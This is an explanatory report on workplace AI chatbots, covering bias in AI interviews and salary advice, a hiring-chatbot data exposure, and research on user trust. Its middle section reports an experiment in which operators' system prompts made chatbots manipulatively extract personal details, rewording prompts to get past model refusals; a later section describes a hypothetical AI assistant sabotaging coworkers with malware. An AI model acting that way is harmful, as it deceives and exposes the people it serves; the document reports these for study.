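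The EEOC gave a similar example of video software that judges applicants' problem-solving from their speech patterns and gives a low rating to someone with a speech impediment. An accent could also put an applicant at a disadvantage if the software mishears an answer and the recruiter relies on the transcript. In the experiment, recruiters also had the recordings. The jobs required fluent English, and Jabarian and Henkel note that the Philippine accent is close to a typical American one. A firm whose applicants speak in more varied ways may therefore get worse results.

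In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint about an automated video interview on behalf of a Deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at Intuit, a software company. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning in the interview, which ran on HireVue's platform, then rejected her and advised her to practise active listening. Both companies denied the allegations, and HireVue said the interview had not used its AI assessment. If HireVue is right, the case is not evidence of biased AI scoring, though poor captions can put a deaf applicant at a disadvantage whether software or a person scores the interview.

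In the experiment, 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to continue with an AI, and another 7% failed for technical reasons. Applicants also rated the AI interviews as less natural. Earlier studies cited in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, found that highly automated interviews affected applicants' sense of control, social presence and fairness.

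An employer that counts only completed interviews could miss the effect of improper questions that drive applicants away. Suppose 100 applicants from each of two groups begin a chat. Everyone in the first group finishes and 60 pass. In the second, 30 people leave when the chatbot asks about their health, and 42 of the remaining 70 pass. Among those who finish, the pass rate is 60% in both groups, so the ratio used in the four-fifths rule is 1.0. Among those who started, the pass rates are 60% and 42%, and the ratio is 0.70, below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

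Surveys link such reactions to how the employer makes its decisions. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,919 job seekers, in which the AI decided alone, advised a human or screened applicants before a human decided. Participants who saw an employer's use of AI as less legitimate were more inclined to withdraw (a correlation of −0.46). The average intention to withdraw was 2.5 out of 5, but people may be less willing to withdraw from a real application, when a job is at stake, than to say in a survey that they would.

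Letting applicants speak to a human would help those who are uncomfortable with the chatbot or whom it misunderstands, but their choice can influence the hiring decision. In the field experiment, applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* uses a model based on the same experiment to examine what happens if employers treat that choice as information about ability. In the model, weaker applicants end up worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random. An employer that offers a human interviewer as an accommodation should therefore hide the choice from whoever makes the hiring decision.

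Human review after a rejection is another possible remedy. Two studies cited in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* found that applicants reacted better to an organisation when a manager reviewed an AI's rejection. This does not prove that the manager corrected any mistakes, and a manager who sees only "employment gap" may repeat the chatbot's error. Human interviewers may also be biased, since some applicants they interviewed in the field experiment reported gender discrimination.

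The experiment did not examine whether the AI's questions were proper. In its guide, PSG asked recruiters to follow up on gaps in employment, and the firm had designed Anna to use the same follow-up strategies. Asking about a gap is much milder than rejecting everyone who has one, and a human recruiter would have asked too. But the consistent questioning that Jabarian and Henkel regard as an advantage of AI interviews would also spread an improper question to far more applicants. If an instruction in the guide led people to disclose illnesses, Anna could follow it in thousands of interviews.

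### Olivia and the password 123456

The information applicants give a chatbot also has to be kept secure. Many McDonald's restaurants in the United States screen applicants with Olivia, a Paradox.ai chatbot that collects names, contact details and the hours people can work. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into its administration system using "123456" as both username and password. The login belonged to a test account abandoned since 2019, according to Claremont Graduate University (2025).

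The password gave the researchers administrator access to a test restaurant, and a second flaw exposed real applicants' data. ThaiCERT's *Over 64 Million McDonald’s Job Applications at Risk Due to Default Password* (2025) explains that they submitted their own application and found that slightly changing its ID number brought up someone else's. The system checked that they had logged in but not whether they were allowed to see that record. Lilli, McKinsey's chatbot, had the same kind of flaw.

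The researchers guessed a password and changed a number. Neither step involved manipulating a language model, so Futurism's suggestion that Olivia was vulnerable to hackers who know how to "crack LLMs" is misleading. Paradox could have prevented the exposure with ordinary measures, such as deleting the old account, requiring a second login step and checking permissions for every record.

The figure of 64 million counts the records that could be accessed, including contact details and chats. The number of people affected may be smaller, since one person may have applied to several restaurants. Paradox said that the researchers had viewed information about five candidates and that nobody else had accessed the data, but outsiders cannot check whether anyone else did. No applicant is known to have been harmed.

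Paradox also called the oversight an isolated incident that did not affect its other customers. Krebs on Security (2025) questioned how isolated it was, pointing to recent security breaches involving Paradox employees in Vietnam.

An applicant asked about work availability may reveal a medical condition, for example by explaining that they cannot work on Tuesdays because they have dialysis. A chat log keeps that explanation, whereas a form with boxes for each shift would record only the hours. The ADA requires employers to keep medical information from accommodation requests confidential and separate from personnel files. A chatbot that receives such a request during an interview should therefore pass it to a restricted system and remove it from the transcript that recruiters and administrators can open.

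## Pay and career advice that changes with the person asking

An employee preparing for a pay review might ask a chatbot what salary to request. The answer should depend on the job, the employee's experience and the local market, but in several experiments it also depended on whether the person asking was a man or a woman. An employee who follows a low suggestion may ask for less than the employer would have paid.

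### The 2025 salary study

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tested the salary advice given by Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B. Each prompt opened with a short self-description, such as "I am a female". The user then said they were applying for a junior or senior specialist job in Denver, in one of five fields, and asked for a single dollar figure to open the negotiation. The researchers varied the user's sex, ethnicity (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White) or migrant status (expatriate, migrant or refugee), and ran each prompt 30 times.

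The researchers compared every pair of descriptions within a category, such as Black and White users applying for the same job. The advice differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons (about 28%). At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about 20. The models tended to suggest lower salaries to women, people of colour and refugees. The researchers then combined the descriptions with the highest average figures into one profile and those with the lowest into another. The models suggested significantly higher salaries to a "male Asian expatriate" than to a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. Few people would describe themselves that way in one question, but an assistant with a memory could collect the same details over months.

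The paper shows the size of the gaps only in charts. The figure that made headlines came from a separate demonstration with ChatGPT's o3 model, which the paper did not test. TNW's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) reports that o3 advised a woman to ask for $280,000 and a man with the same profile to ask for $400,000. That $120,000 gap is the difference between two individual answers.

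### Why one pair proves little

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different figures. Researchers therefore write two versions of a question that differ in one attribute (paired prompts), ask each version many times in separate conversations, and compare the averages. The four-fifths test for hiring would not work here because it compares selection rates, and this advice doesn't select or reject anyone.

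Here is an example with invented figures. A firm asks its chatbot what salary a payroll analyst should request, five times as a woman and five times as a man:

| Run | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $62,000 | $61,000 |
| 2 | $58,000 | $59,000 |
| 3 | $60,000 | $66,000 |
| 4 | $64,000 | $57,000 |
| 5 | $56,000 | $62,000 |
| Average | $60,000 | $61,000 |

Comparing the woman's lowest answer with the man's highest would give a $10,000 gap, while run 4 alone would suggest that the chatbot favours women by $7,000. The averages differ by $1,000, but the standard error of that difference (roughly how far chance typically moves it) is about $2,100, so these ten answers are compatible with no bias. If the firm ran each version 500 times and got the same averages and spread, the standard error would fall to about $210, and chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

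Repeating one question only measures bias on that question, so good audits also use many different cases. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models by having them estimate a salary for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions, depending on the model and the recruiter role it was given. With GPT-4o Mini in one role, the average gap was $899, although the female version of an individual résumé could get the higher estimate.

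### Audits of newer models

The pay gap persists in newer models. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) sent four models 80,000 requests for negotiation advice, keeping the candidate's qualifications, experience and occupation the same and signalling sex only through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. None of these is a current flagship, but a workplace chatbot may well run on a cheaper or older model.

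The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate, such as flexible hours and stock options. When the candidate had a woman's name, the odds of a higher ranking were about 2.3 times as high for both remote work and parental leave, and 39% lower for stock options. The prompts contained nothing about children or preferences. This kind of bias is harder to notice than a low salary figure, because advice to negotiate for remote work is reasonable, and a woman who receives it cannot know that the chatbot would have told a man to ask for shares.

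Born and colleagues did not test whether people follow such advice, so the effect on actual pay is unknown.

*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions from Indian technology workers about salaries and annual appraisals, including what percentage raise to expect and what counter-offer to make. Changing one detail about the user, such as caste, religion, disability or home area, changed the figure by 20.2% on average. That average ignores whether the figure rose or fell, so it doesn't show that any particular group lost out. It may also include shifts caused by the changed wording itself. For most models, the largest gaps were between rural and urban users.

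### When the gap disappears or reverses

Some audits of current models find no significant gap between demographic groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Candidates gained slightly from being listed first, and this effect was at least as large as any demographic difference in the study.

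This is good evidence, because the researchers also planted artificial biases in the data and their method found the larger ones. But they tested judgements of applicants, not questions about pay, and a model that treats people equally on one task can treat them unequally on another.

Several studies find that models judge women more favourably than men. Knowledge at Wharton describes research in which 11 models gave women and minority candidates slightly higher ratings than White men with identical qualifications. In *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026), AI reviewers approved 70.6% of women's code submissions and 62.9% of men's, although the code was of similar quality. Even in the 2025 salary study, some models were more likely to accept a test answer, right or wrong, if the user was a woman.

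The same model can favour women on one question and men on another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that models from 2024 or earlier were more willing to hire women and rated them as better qualified, but most offered them less money than men. An employer that tested only the hiring question would have concluded that its chatbot favoured women.

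There is less evidence on full performance reviews. IZA@LISER Network's *AI as the evaluator* (2026) summarises experiments by Rainer Michael Rilke and Dirk Sliwka. The experiments did not compare demographic groups. The model avoided low ratings when the evidence was vague, much as human managers do. Given objective performance data, it was more accurate than human raters and showed no leniency. A firm that uses a chatbot for reviews therefore has good reason to give it sales figures or error rates instead of general impressions.

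### A forecast of pay is different from advice

Paired prompts hold job and experience constant, so the overall gender pay gap is weak evidence that these models only describe the labour market. Full-time working women in the United States earned 84 cents for every dollar men earned in 2024, according to a figure that Gerszberg and colleagues cite, but that average compares people in different jobs with different experience.

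Similar men and women may still earn different amounts, so a model asked to predict a woman's pay could be right to give a lower figure. But that figure can be bad advice for an employee who asks what salary to request. Suppose an employer would pay a man or a woman $70,000 for the same job, but women in that job usually settle for $66,000. A chatbot could accurately forecast that a woman will earn $66,000, but if it advises her to request that amount and she does, it has helped cause the lower salary it predicted.

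Advising women to ask for less pay than men might be sensible caution if employers react badly to women who ask for a lot. But a careful human adviser would explain that risk and let the woman decide, whereas a chatbot's answer that gives only a dollar figure leaves the risk out.

The gap in Claude Sonnet 4.6's advice was ten times the gap in Llama's for the same jobs, so the two can't both reflect the market accurately. Nair and colleagues found that the models also differed in which groups they gave higher figures. Kimi K2.5 gave its highest figures to non-binary people and its lowest to men, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave below-average figures to women and non-binary people.

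Their audit includes both kinds of question. DeepSeek V3.2's gaps were largest when it recommended a counter-offer, while Sarvam 105B's were largest when it predicted a graduate's starting salary. A firm that tests only one kind of question could therefore miss a problem with the other.

Born and colleagues reject a similar defence of the advice about flexible work, that women may on average want it more. They argue that applying a group average to someone who has stated no preference is discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They also cite research in which men's and women's preferences for family-friendly terms became more similar once the long-term cost in pay was clear. Their argument is convincing for a chatbot, because it could ask the employee what matters to them.

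### How the bias gets in

Paired prompts show that the answers differ, but not why. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could be the training text, later training, the system prompt or how the model samples words.

These differences may come from training text, since people have written a great deal about mothers seeking flexible hours and men negotiating for shares. In the Born study, most of the terms that models ranked higher for women were ones that 500 American adults associated with caregivers, and most of the terms ranked higher for men were ones they associated with breadwinners.

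After this first stage, developers usually train a model on people's judgements of its answers, a step called preference tuning. Raters can easily mark down an openly sexist sentence, but they are much less likely to notice that a salary figure is $2,000 too low, because they see one answer at a time. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ten bias tests on ten models that fit this explanation. When asked directly to compare groups, the typical model answered "equal" 98% of the time, but eight less direct tests still found bias. When the models had to choose between equal candidates, they mostly favoured women, but their free writing tended to follow stereotypes. Tuning may have overcorrected the choices, though the study did not test that.

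Memory can supply personal details that the employee left out of the current question. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), OpenAI's rules bar ChatGPT from storing sensitive data such as race, religion or health information unless the user explicitly asks. But a harmless-looking preference, such as no meetings during the school run, could still lead a model to treat the user as a caregiver. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that adding user profiles to memory significantly changed the performance of 11 out of 15 models on questions about emotions. Those questions were not about pay, but the profiles should not have affected the answers to them either.

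A firm's documents may record past inequality. If the firm underpaid women and its chatbot bases advice on what people in similar roles received, the chatbot can repeat that pay gap in its advice to other women. Past performance reviews have the same problem. According to Harvard Kennedy School, they often depend on subjective judgements that an employee's demographic characteristics can influence.

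Removing names from these documents would not be enough. Keita and colleagues found that describing the same person with stereotypically male words such as "decisive", instead of female ones such as "empathetic", raised the salary estimate in every combination of model and recruiter role they tested. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive wording in job advertisements led models to favour non-White candidates over White ones, while wording about cultural fit had the opposite effect.

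### What a firm can test on its own chatbot

A public benchmark usually tests a model without the firm's system prompt, documents or memories, any of which can change the result. Guey and colleagues found that different benchmarks ranked the same models so differently that their agreement was no better than chance. Two competing vendors could therefore each truthfully advertise the least biased model by citing different benchmarks.

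The firm can run paired prompts on the chatbot its staff use. It could create two test accounts with the same job, grade and manager but different first names, and use each to ask the chatbot about salaries, raises and promotion. For open-ended answers, testers can count how often the chatbot mentions childcare, shares or leadership roles. The two accounts should ask in separate conversations. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical candidates side by side, the models always ranked them as equal, even when only a hobby differed, so that format could not reveal a preference.

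A third account that duplicates one of the others would show how much the answers vary by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d at the 5% significance level, the firm needs about 16s²/d² runs of each version, where s is the standard deviation of the answers. In the payroll example, s is about $3,300, so detecting a $1,000 gap would take about 174 runs of each version, and a $500 gap would take four times as many.

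Changing only the user's name is a narrow test. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different ways of signalling the same group produced different results. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) rewrote requests for emails and job applications using features more common in women's writing, such as "maybe" and "we". Four older models responded with plainer, less formal drafts, whereas adding a man's or woman's name had no consistent effect. A plainer email may be better, but a less formal job application could disadvantage the applicant. The firm should therefore also vary the style of the question and what the chatbot's memory holds about the user.

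If the tests reveal a gap, adding "be fair" to the system prompt won't reliably close it. Gerszberg and colleagues tried one instruction to evaluate everyone fairly and another to explain the reasoning, and neither consistently reduced bias. For pay questions, the firm could instead withhold the employee's name and personal memories from the model and have the chatbot quote the approved salary range for the job. It should rerun the same paired prompts after making these changes, and again whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or the documents.

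## An experiment with chatbots told to extract personal details

An operator can instruct a chatbot to collect personal details from people while it helps them with something else. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) had 502 people talk to chatbots with or without such instructions. The chatbots that asked most openly collected the most details, but people found them intrusive and lied to them more often. A sympathetic chatbot collected less, but people rated it about as trustworthy as one without the instructions. The conversations stayed on the university's own systems, so participants were not exposed to a real attacker.

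### Four sets of instructions

The researchers used three freely available models, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3, and ran each with four system prompts, making 12 chatbots. The ordinary prompt did not tell the model to collect anything. The direct prompt told it to ask openly for personal information at every turn of the conversation. The user-benefit prompt told it to help with the person's request first and then ask. The sympathetic prompt, which the researchers call "reciprocal", added empathy, short stories about other people's experiences, and assurances of confidentiality. The models refused a plain instruction to collect personal data, but the researchers got around this just by rewording the system prompt.

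The researchers recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and excluded 98 who failed attention checks, barely chatted or gave careless survey answers. They randomly assigned each participant to one chatbot, which left 40 to 45 people per chatbot. Participants could talk about anything they liked, and knew only that the study concerned their experience of a chatbot. At the end, the researchers explained the study's purpose and offered to delete participants' data.

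A language model built for extracting information then counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories, from names to credit card numbers. Its results closely matched a researcher's coding of 60 conversations. Participants also rated the chatbot's privacy risk and trustworthiness on five-point scales, judged whether its questions were excessive, relevant and justified, and said whether they had given it false or incomplete information.

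### What people disclosed, and what bothered them

| System prompt | Personal details disclosed | Conversations showing discomfort with the questions | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fewest, mostly close to none | No figure given | 3 |
| Direct | Most (level with user-benefit) | 33.6% | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most (level with direct) | 19% | 17 |
| Sympathetic | Fewer than these two, more than ordinary | None reported | 4 |

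All three malicious prompts drew out significantly more personal details than the ordinary one. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their income or health conditions. The researchers had expected the user-benefit prompt to collect the most, but it did no better than the direct one, possibly because the two chatbots behaved alike. In 54.1% of its conversations, the direct chatbot, without being instructed to, helped with the person's request before asking for details.

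King's College London's press release *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) states that malicious chatbots can make people reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information. The paper does not give that ratio, which is easy to misread because the ordinary chatbot collected so little that a large multiple could still be a small number of details. If it had averaged 0.4 details per conversation, for example, 12.5 times as many would be five. The press release also calls the sympathetic approach the most effective, which is true only if an attacker cares about avoiding suspicion as well as the amount collected.

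Participants considered the direct and user-benefit chatbots riskier for their privacy than the sympathetic one, and found those chatbots' questions more excessive and less relevant. One person said of a direct chatbot, "I felt like I was being interrogated." The sympathetic chatbot and the ordinary one did not differ significantly in how much participants trusted them or in how relevant and justified participants found their questions. With about 125 people per prompt, the study could have missed a small difference. However, a few people found the sympathetic chatbot's stories about others inauthentic, and one told it that it didn't need the information because it was "just an AI".

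The three malicious versions asked for personal data about equally often, but the sympathetic one probably escaped notice because its questions fitted the conversation better. When someone told a user-benefit chatbot that they were thinking of changing jobs, it asked for their name and age, and they complained that they had wanted advice on applying. The sympathetic chatbot tended to follow up on what the person had just said. One participant who wanted honeymoon ideas ended up telling it that their mother opposed the marriage. People seem to have judged the chatbots by whether each question made sense in context, which is a poor guide to risk because a relevant question can bring out far more sensitive information than an abrupt one about someone's age.

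Participants also protected themselves by lying. Zhan and colleagues sampled 70 people who admitted giving false details and could check 41 of them, mostly against their Prolific records. Forty of the 41 had given false details, and 33 of those 40 had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot. The ordinary chatbot rarely gave anyone a reason to lie, but the sympathetic one asked for personal details as often as the other malicious versions and still accounted for only four cases. The study did not count true details separately, so it is unclear whether the sympathetic chatbot collected more accurate information overall. Even if it did not, a fraudster might prefer its smaller but more reliable set of details.

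The researchers also offered 50 other people a more personalised chat if they filled in an optional form with details such as age and income. Only 12 filled in any of it, and the three who completed every field gave false information. Among people using the largest model, 39 of 40 disclosed something to the user-benefit chatbot and 40 of 43 to the sympathetic one. Part of this gap comes from the design of the form, which had a button for continuing without giving any data, while people in a chat had to avoid each question individually. The researchers also recruited the form group separately instead of randomly assigning people to the form or a chatbot, so the groups may not be comparable.

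The largest model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, collected significantly more personal details than either smaller model. Participants noticed that it asked for too much but did not rate it as a greater privacy risk. Mistral often stopped asking for details after two or three exchanges and just answered questions. A more capable model may therefore carry out an intrusive instruction more persistently. However, three models are too few to establish this, and all are now old.

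### Does sympathy always work?

A smaller experiment supports the finding about suspicion. *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested 84 people with chatbots that adapted their approach to each user. The participants did not notice the manipulation and rated the manipulative chatbot as more empathetic and trustworthy.

In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had at some point found a chatbot empathetic. Most thought that it could neither share their feelings nor care about them, but they still told it highly sensitive things because it seemed to understand their situation and gave useful help. Removing phrases such as "I'm so sorry to hear that" might therefore do little to reduce how much people disclose.

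In four experiments on mental health screening, Raimi, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that people considered a chatbot more judgmental than a human professional in identical conversations, and were less willing to disclose information to it. These results are compatible with those of Zhan and colleagues, who compared chatbots only with one another and with a form. A sympathetic manner may make a chatbot's questions more acceptable, but people may still confide in it less readily than in a person.

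### Employees are not strangers

The participants in the main experiment chatted once with a system they had never seen, and they faced no consequences for their answers. Employees use a staff chatbot repeatedly and under their own names, and their employer operates it. They might tell it more than the participants did, or much less.

Employees might tell a workplace chatbot more because their employer has approved it. In *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) review research on automation and conclude that people tend to assume a system is meant to benefit them, even if its developers had selfish or malicious aims. Workers may not realise, for example, that an upgraded version of familiar equipment now collects personal data.

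A survey of 224 Europeans who used ChatGPT for work gives less direct support for the same conclusion. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) found that people with stronger privacy concerns used ChatGPT less often and for fewer purposes, especially if their organisation had no policy on such tools. A policy may reassure cautious employees, which would be a problem if the approved chatbot asked for too much personal information. But the survey measured use rather than what people typed, and it took place only five months after the enterprise version of ChatGPT launched.

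Fear of the employer, however, can make staff less willing to disclose personal details. Employee assistance programmes offer staff counselling at the employer's expense, but many people interviewed for *Comparing barriers to employee assistance program utilization* doubted that the sessions were confidential. Lloyd, Smeeton and colleagues (2025), in *Workplace Health and Wellbeing in Small and Medium Sized Enterprises (SMEs)*, identified trust as a prerequisite for engagement with wellbeing support at firms in central England. Staff have some reason to be suspicious. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, reports that an investigation by three universities found common monitoring programs had passed workers' names and email addresses to hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. But Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work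 AI Tool Is a Witness*, knows of no proven case of an employer disciplining someone for what they typed into its AI tool.

One of the sympathetic chatbot's methods, telling stories about other people's troubles, could backfire at work. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), people worked on tasks with a talking robot, and they disclosed less about themselves when it told them about its past conversations. One participant worried that it would repeat their words to "another worker later on". A story about somebody else's troubles may sound comforting from an unknown chatbot, but an employee may recognise the colleague in it and expect the chatbot to share their own troubles too.

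Commercial surveys suggest that many employees would still rather confide in software than in HR. Case IQ, which sells whistleblowing software, reports that US employees would be more comfortable reporting misconduct to a chatbot than directly to HR. In Founder Reports' *Workers Are Skipping Their Company's Mental Health Benefits and Talking to AI* (2026), 42.6% of workers said they would talk through work stress with an AI chatbot, and 10.7% said they would use their company's mental health support. These are stated intentions, and the chatbot in the second survey could be an app on the employee's own phone.

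No experiment appears to have randomly assigned employees to different versions of their own employer's chatbot and counted what they disclosed. The numbers from Zhan and colleagues would not apply to a staff chatbot, because an employer already knows its employees' ages and job titles. The chatbot would do more damage by getting employees to reveal an illness, a search for another job or a quarrel with a manager, which they also have the most reason to hide. Many of the study's participants gave false names, but an employee who has signed in cannot, and would have to hide these things by keeping quiet.

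### A wellbeing chatbot that asks too much

Suppose an HR department sets up a chatbot to help staff with stress, and its system prompt tells it to be warm and to understand the whole person. An employee mentions sleeping badly, and the chatbot asks about their marriage, their medication and how much they drink. HR doesn't intend to exploit the answers, but the conversation could closely resemble one with the sympathetic chatbot in the experiment.

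A narrow purpose would help HR decide which of these questions to rule out, whereas "supporting wellbeing" is too broad to exclude any. For example, a chatbot meant to arrange a lighter workload needs information on which tasks are causing trouble and for how long, but it doesn't need a diagnosis.

Employees have to give consent before the chatbot asks its first question. Zhan and colleagues could explain their purpose afterwards because they could still delete the data, whereas a manager who has read about an employee's depression cannot forget it. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey in which 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. They objected most to sharing it without informed consent, anonymisation and the removal of sensitive details. Consent is weaker at work, because an employee may fear that refusing will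 look uncooperative. Consent means more if employees can get the same help from a person and nobody tracks which option they chose.

Who can read the transcripts matters most, and a chatbot set up with good intentions can mislead people about this as badly as a malicious one. Microsoft states that a firm's administrators can view staff conversations with Copilot, and the Mozilla Foundation quotes a similar statement from OpenAI about its enterprise service. A chatbot instructed to be reassuring may still tell an employee that the conversation will stay between them. The operator should forbid such promises and have the application display a fixed notice that names who can read the chat.

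Japan's rules on staff mental health offer a stricter model. Employers there must survey their staff at least once a year but may see only group data, not individual results, according to *Development of an artificial intelligence model to estimate psychiatrist-assessed mental health–related presenteeism*. A wellbeing chatbot could follow the same rule, as long as the groups were large enough. Reporting that one person in a team of four has panic attacks would not protect anyone's privacy.

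Removing names from transcripts is a much weaker safeguard. Participants in the main experiment had agreed to let the researchers publish their conversations anonymously, but Zhan and colleagues decided against it because a few dates and job changes could be enough to identify someone. An employee's coworkers would need even fewer clues. Readers can also infer things the employee never stated, and Zhan and colleagues cite research indicating that language models can do this even from partial or inaccurate details. For example, someone who asks for every second Thursday off and mentions constant tiredness may have revealed that they are having medical treatment.

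A malicious operator could display all the right notices and ignore them. An intruder could also rewrite the system prompt, as CodeWall said it could have done at McKinsey, and make a chatbot intrusive without changing the notices. Someone other than the chatbot's owner should therefore check who has opened the transcripts and test what the chatbot asks. The tester could pose as invented employees and count the requests for personal details. In about 85% of the experiment's conversations with chatbots given the ordinary prompt, the chatbot rarely asked for personal data. Waiting for complaints would be much less reliable, because hardly anyone complained about the sympathetic chatbot.

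## What failures do to employees' willingness to use chatbots

People can react only to failures that they notice or hear about. Hardly anyone complained about the sympathetic chatbot in the disclosure experiment, while thousands saw Tay's tweets. Several experiments show that when one AI system visibly fails, people think worse of other AI systems too. The evidence that employees then stop using their own firm's chatbot is much weaker, because most of these experiments measured opinions and few recorded what people did.

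### An assistant that sabotages its colleagues

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether people blame all AI systems for the misconduct of one. In Study 1, 720 Americans read about an assistant, described as either a chatbot or a human, in a department with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant installed malicious software on company equipment so that it could use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted its coworkers' work and got many of them into trouble. In the other version, the assistant installed ordinary software by the standard procedure and nothing went wrong.

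Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to behave immorally in other ways, such as breaking the law, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). They also rated chatbot or human assistants in general, depending on which kind their story featured.

Study 2 repeated the experiment with 684 people, but the assistant now had a name, Ezal. Participants rated Ezal, AIs in general and humans in general. The table shows the average ratings, with each general group rated by people who had read about one of its members:

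| Who participants rated | After ordinary conduct | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: the chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 |
| Study 1: the human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 |
| Study 1: chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Study 1: human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| Study 2: Ezal, described as an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 |
| Study 2: Ezal, described as a human | 2.70 | 5.58 |
| Study 2: AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
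| Study 2: humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

The paper measures effects with partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the sabotage explains after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. In Study 1, it was 0.13 for the group. The paper reports 0.28 for the assistant, but its test statistic implies about 0.46. In Study 2, the figures were 0.65 for Ezal and 0.06 for the groups, where only the rating of AIs changed significantly. The sabotage therefore damaged the assistant's reputation most, but it also clearly affected opinions of other AIs.

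It also made participants expect less good behaviour from AIs and think AIs deserved less moral concern. These effects on the group were smaller, at 0.01 and 0.03 in Study 2.

### Why the blame spread to all AIs but not to all humans

Psychologists have found that people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Manoli and colleagues suggest that this explains their results. People know both kind and cruel humans, so one bad human tells them little about the rest, but they may think of AIs as much the same. In Study 1, however, blame also spread from one human assistant to others, perhaps because participants could easily picture personal assistants as a single type.

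The researchers present this as speculation because they did not measure how similar participants thought the members of each group were. Between the studies, they also widened the groups, gave the assistant a name and had everyone rate both humans and AIs. Any of these changes could have stopped the blame from spreading to humans.

The ratings also suggest a simpler explanation: participants already expected a fair amount of immoral behaviour from humans, so they learned little from one more example. Even after the sabotage, they rated AIs in general as less likely to behave immorally than humans in general, so the "double standard" refers only to how far opinions moved. If opinions of AI move easily because people have little experience of it, the effect may weaken as they use it more. Only 21% of the participants in Study 2 reported using AI or robotic devices at work.

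Both studies used invented stories and measured moral judgements immediately afterwards, not chatbot use. The chatbot in the story also intended harm, unlike the chatbots in most of the cases described earlier. Copilot had no intent to leak data, and an employee could consider it unsafe without considering it immoral. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether someone would still ask a staff chatbot about parental leave.

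### Errors that count against the next system

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, studied mistakes in government services, which are more like a wrong leave figure from a chatbot than sabotage is. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, people read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 to 32 hours a week after a recalculation. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same work in Kentucky was to make mistakes.

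The average was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a fairly small difference (0.36 standard deviations). The gap was similar among people who worked or had trained in technology. People generalise an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalise one person's failure to other people, which the researchers call algorithmic transference.

They also tested the explanation that people think algorithms are all alike. Participants did rate algorithms as more similar to one another than people doing the same work were. In another study, the researchers told some participants that different states used different contractors and that the algorithms had little in common. Among these participants, expected failure ratings no longer differed significantly between the algorithm (4.64) and the person (4.45). This is better evidence for the explanation than Manoli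 and colleagues had, because the researchers changed how similar the algorithms seemed. It also counts against the idea that people just expect more mistakes from algorithms, since being told that the algorithms differed should not have changed that expectation.

The two papers disagree on one point. In Manoli and colleagues' Study 1, blame did not spread significantly further among chatbots than among human assistants. They attribute this to personal assistants being a narrow group, but the officials in Longoni and colleagues' studies were an equally narrow one. Study 1 may have missed a small difference, since the group rating rose by 1.19 points for chatbots and 0.82 for human assistants, a gap just short of significance (p = 0.07).

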